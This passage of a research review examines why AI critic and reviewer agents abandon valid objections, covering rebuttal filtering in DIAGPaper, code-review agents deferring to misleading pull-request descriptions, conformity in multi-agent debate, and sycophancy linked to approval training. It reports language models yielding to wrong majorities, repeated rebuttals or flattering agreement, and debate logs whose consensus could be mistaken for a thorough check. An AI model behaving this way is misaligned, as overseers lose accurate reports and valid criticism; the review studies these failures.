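In *DIAGPaper*, a rebuttal can do more than lower the weight of a criticism. It can take the criticism off the list that the user sees. The process runs as follows:

1. A model reads the paper and writes a set of questions about it, for instance whether the differences between its results are statistically significant. Each question goes to its own reviewer agent.
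2. The reviewer agents list weaknesses and note where in the paper each one occurs.
3. An author agent reads the whole paper and labels each weakness fully valid, partially valid or invalid. It also rates how strongly the paper supports the criticism.
4. The two sides argue for up to three rounds, under the stopping rules described earlier.
5. The system removes weaknesses whose combined score for validity and evidence is too low. The cut-off is 0.4.
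6. It ranks the rest by severity and shows the user the top few.

The author agent therefore does part of the judging, although its role is to challenge the criticism. Its low rating may be enough to put a valid objection below the cut-off, even if the reviewer agent never concedes. The same two ratings make up half of the severity score in the last step, so an objection that survives the debate can still go unnoticed.

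"Valid" also has a narrower meaning in this system than it does here. The researchers count a weakness as valid if it is well grounded in the paper and supported by specific passages, but they don't assess whether the paper's scientific claims are true. Suppose the reviewer agent correctly objects that test records leaked, but the manuscript contains the sentence "We removed duplicates." The author agent can cite that sentence, and the reviewer agent has no evidence to contradict it. The filter would then remove the objection, as designed, even though it is correct.

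On average, about 40 per cent of the weaknesses survive the filter. For one paper, on language models for antibodies, 12 reviewer agents raised 36 weaknesses, and 14 remained after the debate. One of those removed was a complaint that the paper had not tried other training methods. The author agent pointed to the paper's explanation of its choice and to its experiments, and the criticism ended with a score of 0.32. If the explanation was sound, the concession was justified.

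To see whether the rebuttals helped overall, the researchers tested the system with and without the author agent on ReviewCritique, a set of human reviews of 100 papers. Area chairs had marked each segment of those reviews as valid or invalid. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (how well the system's weaknesses match the valid ones that people wrote) with recall (how many of the people's valid weaknesses the system's list covers):

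$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score was 50.23 with the author agent and 45.19 without it, a bigger drop than the researchers saw when they removed any other part of the system. So the debate improved the final list by this measure, at least with the models the researchers used, which date from 2024 or earlier.

But F1 can rise even when a reviewer drops valid objections. This table uses the 36 weaknesses from the antibody paper, 14 of which survived, and assumes that people had found 20 valid weaknesses in it. The matches are invented.

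| | Before the rebuttals | After the rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses on the list | 36 | 14 |
| Of these, matching a valid human criticism | 15 | 10 |
| Precision | 42% | 71% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 54 | 59 |

In this example, the debate removes a third of the correct objections, yet the score rises by five points, about as much as in the real test. The published comparison reports F1 and a measure of how specific the criticisms are, but not the two recall figures that would show such a loss.

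It isn't clear how well the system avoids invalid criticisms either. The researchers report a score of 14.92 for DIAGPaper and 18.80 for GPT-4o on its own, where lower is better. To get this score, they divide a system's overlap with the invalid human criticisms by the product of its precision and recall on the valid ones. Working backwards from the published figures, DIAGPaper's overlap with invalid criticisms comes to about 40, and GPT-4o's was 41. Most of the advantage comes from the bottom of the fraction, where DIAGPaper does better on valid criticisms. (Both overlaps may be high partly because the measure rewards loosely similar text.)

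Three doctoral students also judged 50 weaknesses, drawn from DIAGPaper and four other systems, that matched nothing in the human reviews. They accepted 88.9 per cent of DIAGPaper's, the same share as for a simpler reviewing system with no rebuttals, and 71.4 per cent of GPT-4o's. The DIAGPaper criticisms they rejected usually asked for too much, such as large experiments outside the paper's scope. An author agent should find those easy to rebut, so the reviewer agents evidently keep some unreasonable objections through the debate along with the good ones. The students judged only weaknesses in the systems' output, so their judgements don't show how many sound ones the debate had removed.

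Researchers could use ReviewCritique to estimate how often the filter removes valid objections. Its area chairs marked 1,374 segments of human reviews as valid and 364, about a fifth of the total, as invalid. Researchers could give all 1,738 segments to the author agent as objections and count how many of each kind the filter removes. The area chairs' labels are opinions, not independent proof, but the count would be much closer to a capitulation rate than F1 is.

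### Deference in code review before any rebuttal

Code offers firmer evidence about who was right, because a later fix can show that a bug was real. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence in CRBugBench, a test with 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company. In each task, an agent reviews a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program with its author's title and description. The agent isn't told that the change contains a bug that people later confirmed. Yang and colleagues checked 40 bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material available.

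The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 per cent of the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7 per cent. Performance was as much as 25.5 per cent lower on the company's code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

Some of the misses involved deference to the author. Yang and colleagues found cases in which an agent trusted a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code. These cases came from a close reading of 20 tasks on which agents had got different results, so they show that this happens but not how often. The author never replies in these tasks. If an agent accepts a misleading description, it raises no objection, and a study that counts only withdrawn objections will miss the error.

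Agents also did worse on pull requests meant to fix a bug. After controlling for the size of the change and other differences, their odds of finding the new bug were about half those for changes that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent focuses on whether the promised fix is plausible. If so, the author's stated purpose for the change influences the review even when that statement is true.

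A critic of code is still better placed than a critic of papers, since it can often check its objections by running the program. The agents in this test seldom did so. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 per cent, and both used most of their other turns to read and search. Nobody disputed their findings, however, and they might run more code if an author did.

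Human reviewers also missed about half of the bugs in the open-source tasks, partly because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that people caught before and after the change was merged. They calculated that the best agent and the human reviewers together would have caught 82.1 per cent. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at spotting severe bugs.

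### When developers dispute a comment

Review agents already work on real projects, where the author is usually a person who can reply. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that three agents (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) left on pull requests in 341 projects. Someone on the project marked 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's.

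These rates say little about validity. Marking a comment as resolved closes the discussion, but a developer can do that without changing the code. An unresolved comment can also be correct. Most of them never got an argument at all: of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received a reply. (Correct criticism that the author ignores is a different problem from correct criticism that the critic withdraws.)

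Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of the discussions by why the comment stayed open. The table omits the smaller or less relevant groups, and the last column adds what each kind of reply would mean for an agent deciding whether to withdraw its objection.

| Developer's response | Discussions | What it means for the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 | The agent may not be able to check |
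| The comment is wrong | 67 | Withdraw it if the developer is right |
| The code already handles this | 12 | The agent can look |
| Acknowledged, but postponed or accepted as a trade-off | 44 | The objection still stands |
| Agreed, but left the discussion open | 114 | The objection was accepted |

The first row contains the hardest cases. In 64 of those 112 discussions, the developer cited something specific to the project that the agent could not see. In one, the agent questioned how a program recorded its messages, and the developer answered that this was intentional. Such a reply may well be true, and someone who has worked on the project for years deserves some trust. But an author agent can give the same reply without that experience, and the critic is no more able to check it.

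A developer who promises to fix a problem in a later change has conceded that the objection has some merit. If the reviewing agent then withdraws the objection, or reports that the current change has no outstanding problems, it drops an objection that nobody has answered.

The categories describe the developers' reasons, so they don't show how often agents withdrew their comments. Cynthia and colleagues placed 12 discussions in a group where the developer questioned the agent's claim. In one of these, the developer asked the agent whether it was sure and told it to check how the project used a file. That challenge tests whether the agent will stand by its comment, but the developer's message doesn't show whether it did. No one independently checked the developers' verdicts, so some of the 67 comments they called wrong may have been right.

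The clearest case of an agent backing down over a real bug is still the one that Qiu and Gill verified by hand, in which an auditing agent accepted a general argument that cited no code. Both sides were agents, as they would be in an automated system, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

CRBugBench's source material could help to provide valid objections paired with real author replies that failed to answer them. When Yang and colleagues collected bugs from human reviews, they discarded discussions in which the developer's replies clarified or declined the concern. That suited their purpose, since declined concerns are often mistaken. But some of the discarded concerns must have been correct, and a later bug fix to the same lines would identify them. Researchers could give each of these objections and its reply to a critic agent, see whether the agent withdraws the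 objection, and check the original discussion to see whether the human reviewer did.

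## How do group discussions converge on a wrong answer?

Some systems let several critics discuss their views before they reach a verdict. The others can then persuade a critic to drop a valid objection, even if the author is not involved. Most experiments on groups use quiz questions and agents of equal standing. In most of those described here, discussion left the group less accurate than a simple vote based on its members' first answers.

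### Unanimous majorities

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this alone almost never made a mistake. In the main experiment, each participant first heard several other people answer, all of them actors, who on some trials all chose the same wrong line. On those trials, participants gave the wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 per cent. A single actor choosing the wrong line had hardly any effect, and increasing the number beyond three added little.

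BenchForm, the test Weng and colleagues used to measure conformity rates, copies this arrangement, with the model under test answering last. In one version, the six scripted agents have no history. In another, called Trust, they answer five earlier questions correctly before they all give a wrong answer. Of the questions each model got right alone, the table shows how many it got wrong in the group. All five models date from 2024.

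| Model | No history | After five rounds in which the others were right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% |

When the group had answered correctly in earlier rounds, four of the five models became more likely to follow it into an error. For Llama 3 70B, just one such round raised the rate to 33.9 per cent. Nobody told the models who had been right in the earlier rounds, so they had to judge those answers themselves. A critic might similarly defer to an author agent that is wrong if that agent has fairly won several earlier disputes.

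The effect of an ally is much less clear for models than for people. Weng and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B in a setup called Doubt, in which the other agents are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one. They report that conformity fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to three. A model that errs in this setup has rejected a correct answer, so the drop doesn't show that dissent protects a model from a wrong majority. The closer parallel is a critic that stubbornly rejects a correct rebuttal from an author that has been wrong before.

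In the Trust version, the agents that dissent by giving the right answer gave wrong answers in the earlier rounds. Asch's participants had no such reason to distrust their ally. Weng and colleagues also report that a single dissenter made Qwen2 72B conform more under Trust, from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent. However, 30.0 is the model's Doubt rate in their main results (its Trust rate is 30.5), so they may have mislabelled the comparison.

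Two models were asked to explain answers on which they appeared to have followed the group. Llama 3 70B's explanations acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's in only 7 of 260. A critic's own account is therefore a poor way to tell whether it followed the others.

### What happens in a debate

In these tests the majority follows a script and never changes its mind. In multi-agent debate, all the agents can. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a common form of the procedure:

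1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent then receives the question again, with its own answer and the answers of the others. The prompt tells it to use them as advice and revise its opinion.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, so none of them sees the others' new answers until the next round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the commonest answer becomes the group's answer.

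No agent in this procedure is assigned to find faults, and none is defending its own work to a critic. Each agent is also invited in its prompt to change its answer, whereas a critic is usually told to look for errors. Both differences could make debaters more likely than critics to give in.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three agents, built from small models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Each team answered 100 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, a range of academic subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and repeated the test with five random samples. The paper compared the majority vote on the first answers with the majority vote after two rounds of debate.

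Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and question set. On the common-sense questions it fell for all ten teams. Outnumbering the weakest model did not protect the stronger ones:

| Team | Common sense | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |

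The figures are changes in percentage points after debate. Most of the changes in the first two rows are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the strongest evidence is in the third row. On MMLU, the team of two Llamas and one Mistral scored 43.6 per cent after debate, while a Llama working alone scored 55.6 per cent.

Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two shared it. This resembles Asch's result, but the difficulty of the questions could also explain it. A right answer that nobody else gives is more common on hard questions, where the agent was probably less sure to begin with.

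Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the agents prioritise accuracy. They used a prompt that promised a payoff of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and told each agent to maximise its total. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases increased it. The result would make sense if the agents were treating agreement as evidence, because an agent that takes two matching answers from other agents as a sign that it is wrong will switch to maximise its payoff. A critic told to value accuracy above harmony may fail in the same way.

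### Ten copies of one model

A vote on agents' first answers is a weak baseline for debate, because debating agents also get extra attempts at the question. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) added a control for this, called isolated self-correction. They ran teams of ten agents, all using one small model, for three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the control, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A "noise" condition showed agents the reasoning of peers working on unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote.

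The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, awkward numbers into school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

| Questions | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
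| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens as self-correction.

A single Qwen agent answered 25.6 per cent of the GSM-Hard questions correctly at the first attempt. Debate more than doubled that score, but agents that never read one another's responses improved just as much. Earlier gains credited to debate may therefore not have come from the exchange between agents.

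Bertalanič and Fortuna divide the failures of debate into three kinds. In one, which they call sycophantic conformity, an agent adopts the most common answer among its peers. They report a rate as high as 85.5 per cent, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but this includes agents that held the most common answer all along. Before any exchange, an average of 87.2 per cent of the Qwen agents already shared an answer. It is fairer to compare agreement after debate with agreement after self-correction. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, agreement was 90.1 per cent after debate and 81.7 per cent after self-correction. For Llama on GSM-Hard, it was 67.6 and 46.5 per cent. Reading one another's responses therefore did make agents agree more, but the effect was much smaller than 85.5 per cent.

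Contextual fragility means that extra text disrupts an agent's reasoning without drawing it towards the group. Ministral agents showed this on GSM-Hard, where they abandoned 70 per cent of their right answers in the last round of debate. They also agreed with each other less after debate (42.3 per cent) than after self-correction (55.2 per cent), which rules out simple conformity as the main cause. In 100 of Ministral's 300 question attempts, self-correction succeeded and debate failed. In 56 of those 100, most of the ten agents had been right before the debate. A critic could similarly drop a valid objection because a long rebuttal has disrupted its reasoning.

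In consensus collapse, at least one agent ends with the right answer but the vote goes to a wrong one. This happened on 32.3 per cent of GSM-Hard questions for Ministral and on 24.3 per cent of MMLU-Hard questions for Llama. It also happens when agents correct their own answers without discussion. On MMLU-Hard, it was more common after self-correction than after debate for all three models, reaching 41.7 per cent for Llama. Agents that work separately give more varied answers, so there are more right answers that can be outvoted.

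The main effect of debate was to stop new right answers from appearing. At least one Qwen agent was right on 75.3 per cent of the MMLU-Hard questions before any exchange, 74.3 per cent after debate, and 87.7 per cent after self-correction. Some of the gap between debate and self-correction is luck, since ten agents that spread their guesses over four options will often hit the right one.

### If discussion were neutral

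Choi and colleagues explain formally why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. It picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights and reads the other agents' answers. It then adds one unit to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Let $a$ be an agent's weight on the right answer, $S$ its total weight and $p = a/S$ its belief in the right answer. If the agent reads $n$ answers and $c$ of them are right, its new belief is

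$$p' = \frac{a + c}{S + n}$$

Suppose that the agents it reads hold, on average, the same belief $p$. It should then expect $np$ of the $n$ answers to be right, and since $a = pS$,

$$E[p'] = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p$$

The expected belief does not change during the discussion, which makes the process a martingale. A particular discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. This holds, for example, when identical agents all read one another's responses.

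If three agents each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a single wrong one, each has a belief of 2/3 in the right answer.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| Two | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| One | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| None | 1/27 | 2/6 |

The agents' average belief afterwards is still 2/3, but the probability that all three give the same answer rises from 33 per cent in the first round to 39 per cent in the second. It never passes 47 per cent, however long they talk, because each new round changes their beliefs less as the weight from earlier rounds builds up.

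Real groups often agree far more than that, so the next model gives the agents no memory of their earlier views. In each round, every agent copies one of the three latest answers at random, its own included. If two agents are right and one is wrong, each has a 2/3 chance of being right in the next round, so the expected share of right answers again stays the same. But there is a 22 per cent chance that only one agent is right after that round, and from there a 30 per cent chance that all three are wrong after the following one. Once all three agree, they have no other answer to copy, so the discussion is over.

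The group always becomes unanimous eventually, with a probability of 2/3 on the right answer and 1/3 on the wrong one. A vote before the discussion would certainly have been right, because two of the three agents started with the right answer. Discussion helps a group that starts with only one right agent, because a vote would fail. But here, groups more often start with most agents right. If each agent has a 2/3 chance of starting with the right answer, an immediate vote succeeds 74 per cent of the time, while copying until everyone agrees succeeds 67 per cent of the time.

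Choi and colleagues' experiments with five agents fit this picture fairly well. Across seven question sets, a vote on the first answers of Qwen2.5 7B was right 76.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8 per cent after two rounds of debate and 70.5 per cent after five. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 72.4, 69.3 and 67.6 per cent. In a more direct check, Choi and colleagues repeated single rounds five times, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

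Other results in the same paper fit less well. The paper describes the agents' average accuracy as "essentially flat" over five rounds, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4 to 69.8 per cent after a single exchange.

Real agents break the model's assumptions. They read arguments, and may find a sound proof more persuasive than a faulty one. They may give extra weight to the majority, or to whichever agent comes first in the prompt. Agents in a mixed team start with different beliefs, and each agent in a larger system may read only some of the others' messages. Any of these differences can move a discussion towards the right answer or away from it.

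Voting helps only when the right answer is the one each agent is most likely to give. If a base model is most likely to give a particular wrong answer, a vote among ten copies will produce that answer more reliably than a single copy would.

### Confidence and agreement

Confident agents may lead the others astray, but the evidence for this is thin. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another defended a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge, also a language model, often chose the false answer. The experiment tested a judge's choice between two speakers, not how an error spreads through a group. Kim and Khashabi's results with casual, assertive challenges also suggest that a confident manner can sway a model, but they involve a single challenger.

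In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt listed the most confident peers first. Between 78.5 and 95.6 per cent of the first-round ratings on GSM-Hard were exactly 100. Agents with correct answers were only 1.6 to 4.6 points more confident than those with wrong answers, so the ratings barely helped agents decide whom to follow.

Confidence scores became even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones after debate. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents with right answers were 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong answers after self-correction, but only 1.4 points more confident after debate. The gap was just 0.7 points when agents read about unrelated problems, so the extra text may have narrowed it, whatever its content.

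Agents matched the most common peer answer more often than the most confident peer's answer, for instance 85.5 against 79.1 per cent for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. This is only weak evidence that the number of peers who agreed mattered more than their confidence, because most agents claimed full confidence and the most confident peer usually held the most common answer. A better test would give the same group the same wrong answer in a hesitant and a confident version.

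Agreement can be good evidence if the agents have not seen one another's answers. In the three-agent example, the agents all agree in a third of first rounds, and those unanimous answers are right 89 per cent of the time. After the agents have copied one another until they all agree, they are right 67 per cent of the time, the same as one agent alone, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond a single agent's answer.

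Larger models can show the same pattern. When Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a small test with Qwen2.5 32B on GSM-Hard, an average of 96.5 per cent of the agents shared an answer after debate, but the group's answer was right only 58.6 per cent of the time. With self-correction, agreement fell to 79.3 per cent and accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent. The debating teams changed none of their group answers between the second and third rounds. Someone reading the log might well have mistaken the ten agents' agreement for a thorough check.

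Copies of one model can agree on a wrong answer even before they discuss it. Qwen 7B agents that had not yet read one another's responses gave the same answer 87.2 per cent of the time on MMLU-Hard. A single agent was right on only 57.3 per cent of those questions, so their mistakes evidently had a common source.

### When discussion helps

Debate sometimes improves a group's accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard, debate raised the team's accuracy from 86 to 90 per cent, while self-correction raised it to 87. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered accuracy from 73 to 72 per cent. Each set had 100 questions, so these differences amount to a few questions.

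Alongside the gain on MMLU-Hard, 3.3 per cent of the agents' answers went from wrong to right in the first exchange and only 0.6 per cent from right to wrong. The other models mostly lacked this pattern of rare changes, most of them corrections. If newer and stronger reasoning models share it, the losses in the older experiments may overstate the danger today, but a test of one small model is too little evidence to tell.

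Wynn and colleagues also found gains in 9 of their 30 comparisons. The largest was 5.6 points on MMLU, for the team with one agent running each of the three models. In *Debate or Vote*, Qwen scored 83.0 per cent on common-sense questions with a vote on the first answers and 85.7 per cent after two rounds of debate.

Some of the older evidence for debate is weaker than it looks. Choi and colleagues found that the method used to extract answers from the agents' text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. With an extraction method from earlier work, debate scored 75.3 per cent on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0 per cent and debate scored 88.7.

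Choi and colleagues also estimated how much a group could gain if its members never abandoned a right answer. They used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right and let the others keep revising. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 83 per cent, compared with 71 per cent in ordinary debate. This overstates the benefit of firmness, because the score also counts agents that kept guessing until they happened to be right. Still, it shows that discussion could work better if agents kept their right answers and revised only their wrong ones. The same is true of a critic reading a rebuttal.

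### Panels of critics, and a single critic

Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that a panel of critics is often several copies of one model. If these copies exchange their reasoning to reach a joint verdict, they are in much the same position as the debaters in these experiments.

Unlike a quiz team, however, a panel of critics does not have to vote or settle on one answer. It can report every objection that any critic still holds, and someone can check each one. A valid objection then survives if at least one critic keeps it. By that measure, the loss from discussion in the MMLU-Hard tests was larger than the accuracy figures suggest. At least one Llama agent was right on 89.3 per cent of questions after self-correction and on 69.3 per cent after debate, though lucky guesses again account for part of the gap.

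A critic facing a single author is not outnumbered. Asch's participants hardly ever gave way to one opponent, but language models often do, as the quiz experiments with a single challenger showed. The formal model suggests one reason: the defender may refuse to change its position.

Suppose a critic starts with a weight of 2 on "there is a data leak" and 1 on "there is not", and updates by Choi and colleagues' rule. The leak is real, but the author answers "there is no leak" in every round. Because the author's belief differs from the critic's, the critic's expected belief in the leak can drift. It falls from 67 per cent to 53 after one round, 46 after two and 41 after three. The author gives no new reasons, but the critic treats each repetition as fresh evidence, and by the third round it leans towards dropping a valid objection.

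## Why does a model give way when it was right?

Even a critic with a valid objection should often become less sure of it after a good reply, because it can't be certain it was right. Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much its confidence should drop, and only a larger drop needs a special explanation.

### How much a rebuttal is worth

Suppose a critic is 80 per cent sure that test records leaked into the training file. If there is no leak, the author will come up with a plausible rebuttal 90 per cent of the time. If there is one, a fluent author will still manage it 60 per cent of the time. After reading a plausible rebuttal, the critic's confidence should be

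$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{rebuttal}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.73$$

So the critic should be slightly less sure and keep its objection. To bring it below 50 per cent, a reply would have to be more than four times as likely without a leak as with one. Here is the same calculation for other replies, again with invented figures:

| What the author sends | Chance if there is no leak | Chance if there is a leak | Confidence in the leak afterwards |
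|---|---|---|---|
| "We removed duplicates", from an author that would write this either way | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| A plausible rebuttal | 90% | 60% | 73% |
| A script and its output, showing no shared records | 70% | 2% | 10% |
| Nothing plausible | 10% | 40% | 94% |

A reply is weak evidence, however well it reads, if a fluent author could write it whether or not the objection is valid. The script would be hard to produce if the leak were real, so it is strong evidence.

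An author that repeats a weak reply adds little independent evidence, because it argues from the same belief each time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which a user counts a chatbot's examples as independent evidence for a belief even though the chatbot chose them by assuming the belief was true.

The critic's initial confidence matters too. The plausible rebuttal in the table would lower a critic's confidence from 95 to 93 per cent, but from 60 to 50 per cent if the critic started out less sure. Experiments on capitulation usually keep only the questions that a model first answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, but the experiments still count reasonable doubt about them as a failure.

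### Do models move too far?

An early experiment confirms that uncertain models give way more. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested small models from four families. Each model saw up to nine scripted participants choose the same wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone. Before seeing these answers, the models were more confident on questions where they never gave way than on those where they sometimes did. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate (correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects). When the participants gave a mixture of wrong answers instead, adding more participants made little difference to its accuracy.

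Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whether the models moved by the right amount. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured that directly. Models chose between two latitudes for a city, then were told the answer of another, fictitious model and how often that model was right. The stated accuracy makes the ideal response easy to calculate. For example, a model that is 80 per cent sure should drop to 63 per cent when a model with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees.

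The models, which included Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, gave far too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. They also tended to keep their earlier answers when they could see them. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. With the answer visible, it switched only when the advice opposed it, so it must have switched in about 39 per cent of the cases with opposing advice. Some of those changes were reasonable, because the advice's stated accuracy went up to 100 per cent. The same model can therefore be both stubborn and too easily swayed, and both tendencies affect a critic that rereads its objection alongside the rebuttal.

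Extra deference does not always make a model less rational. *BASIL* (2025), which separates sycophancy from reasonable updating, found that the effect of deference depends on whether a model already reacts too much or too little to new information. When they were already overreacting, most of the models tested made significantly more errors because of sycophancy.

### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for excess capitulation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues found such a preference in existing comparison data, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

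*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this bias passes from the comparisons to the learned reward and then to the model's behaviour. The direction of the change depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher reward among those the model already gives. In the simplest case, a model agrees with a false claim in a share $p$ of its answers, and a small amount of training of strength $\beta$ changes that share by roughly

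$$\Delta p \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}})$$

where the last bracket is the difference in average reward. If $p$ is 20 per cent, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the difference is 1, the share rises to about 28 per cent. If $p$ is zero, nothing happens. By this account, approval training amplifies an existing tendency, which raises the question of how strong the tendency was beforehand.

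Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, compared small models from four families (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) before and after this later training, using 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the right answer a probability above 80 per cent, then showed it three other models' arguments for one wrong answer. The table gives some results for the tuned Llama.

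| How the wrong answer reached the model | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Three anonymous arguments, deliberately weak | 10.3% |
| Three anonymous arguments, written to persuade | 35.8% |
| One user's forceful assertion | 44.0% |
| Persuasive arguments from three named models, and a line saying that all three agree | 75.8% |
| The same, presented as the model's own earlier replies | 97.8% |
| The same, presented as the output of a tool | 98.0% |

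Kumarappan and Mujoo's headline range of 44 to 98 per cent leaves out the conditions with weak arguments. When the named models' views came in a user's message, weak arguments lowered the share of right answers overturned from 75.8 to 30.3 per cent. Weak arguments still overturned 99.8 per cent of right answers when the views came in a tool's output. A Bayesian critic might reasonably trust a tool more than a user, but not so much that a weak argument from it outweighs a confident correct answer.

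The pretrained versions (Kumarappan and Mujoo's "base models"), which have only learned to predict text, gave way at similar or higher rates. The figures below are for the three named models' arguments and for the same arguments presented as the model's own replies.

| Family | Named models: pretrained | Named models: tuned | Own replies: pretrained | Own replies: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
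| Mistral | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

Each version of a model was tested here only on questions it could answer correctly, so the pretrained and tuned versions got partly different questions. On the questions both could answer, the pretrained version lost at least as many right answers as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral. Zhu and colleagues had already found in 2024 that tuning lowered conformity in the same or earlier versions of these four model families, most of all in Llama and Gemma.

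Deference therefore doesn't require approval training, but approval training may still contribute to it. Tuning also includes training on example answers, which could make models less deferential while approval training makes them more so. A pretrained model may also give the wrong answer for a different reason. After a passage in which three speakers agree on B, "B" is a likely next word whether or not it is true.

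The way Kumarappan and Mujoo measured the effect makes this second problem worse. They ended the main prompts with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to produce a letter without reasoning first. Inserting a sentence that named a wrong letter as the correct answer, with no supporting argument, overturned 64 per cent of right answers. Some of those reversals could come from the model completing a familiar phrase.

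The percentages also come from the model's internal state three quarters of the way through its processing. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted an answer as lost if that state was more like the states that go with the wrong letter. Without the forced ending, the rate under four unanimous peers was 68 per cent instead of 80. It fell to 49 per cent when they calibrated the measure on more questions, while the rate with no wrong peers rose to 39 per cent. They attribute this to the extra questions matching the test less well. Even so, the size of the effect is much less certain for a model that writes its reply freely, as a critic does.

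### Where the influence enters

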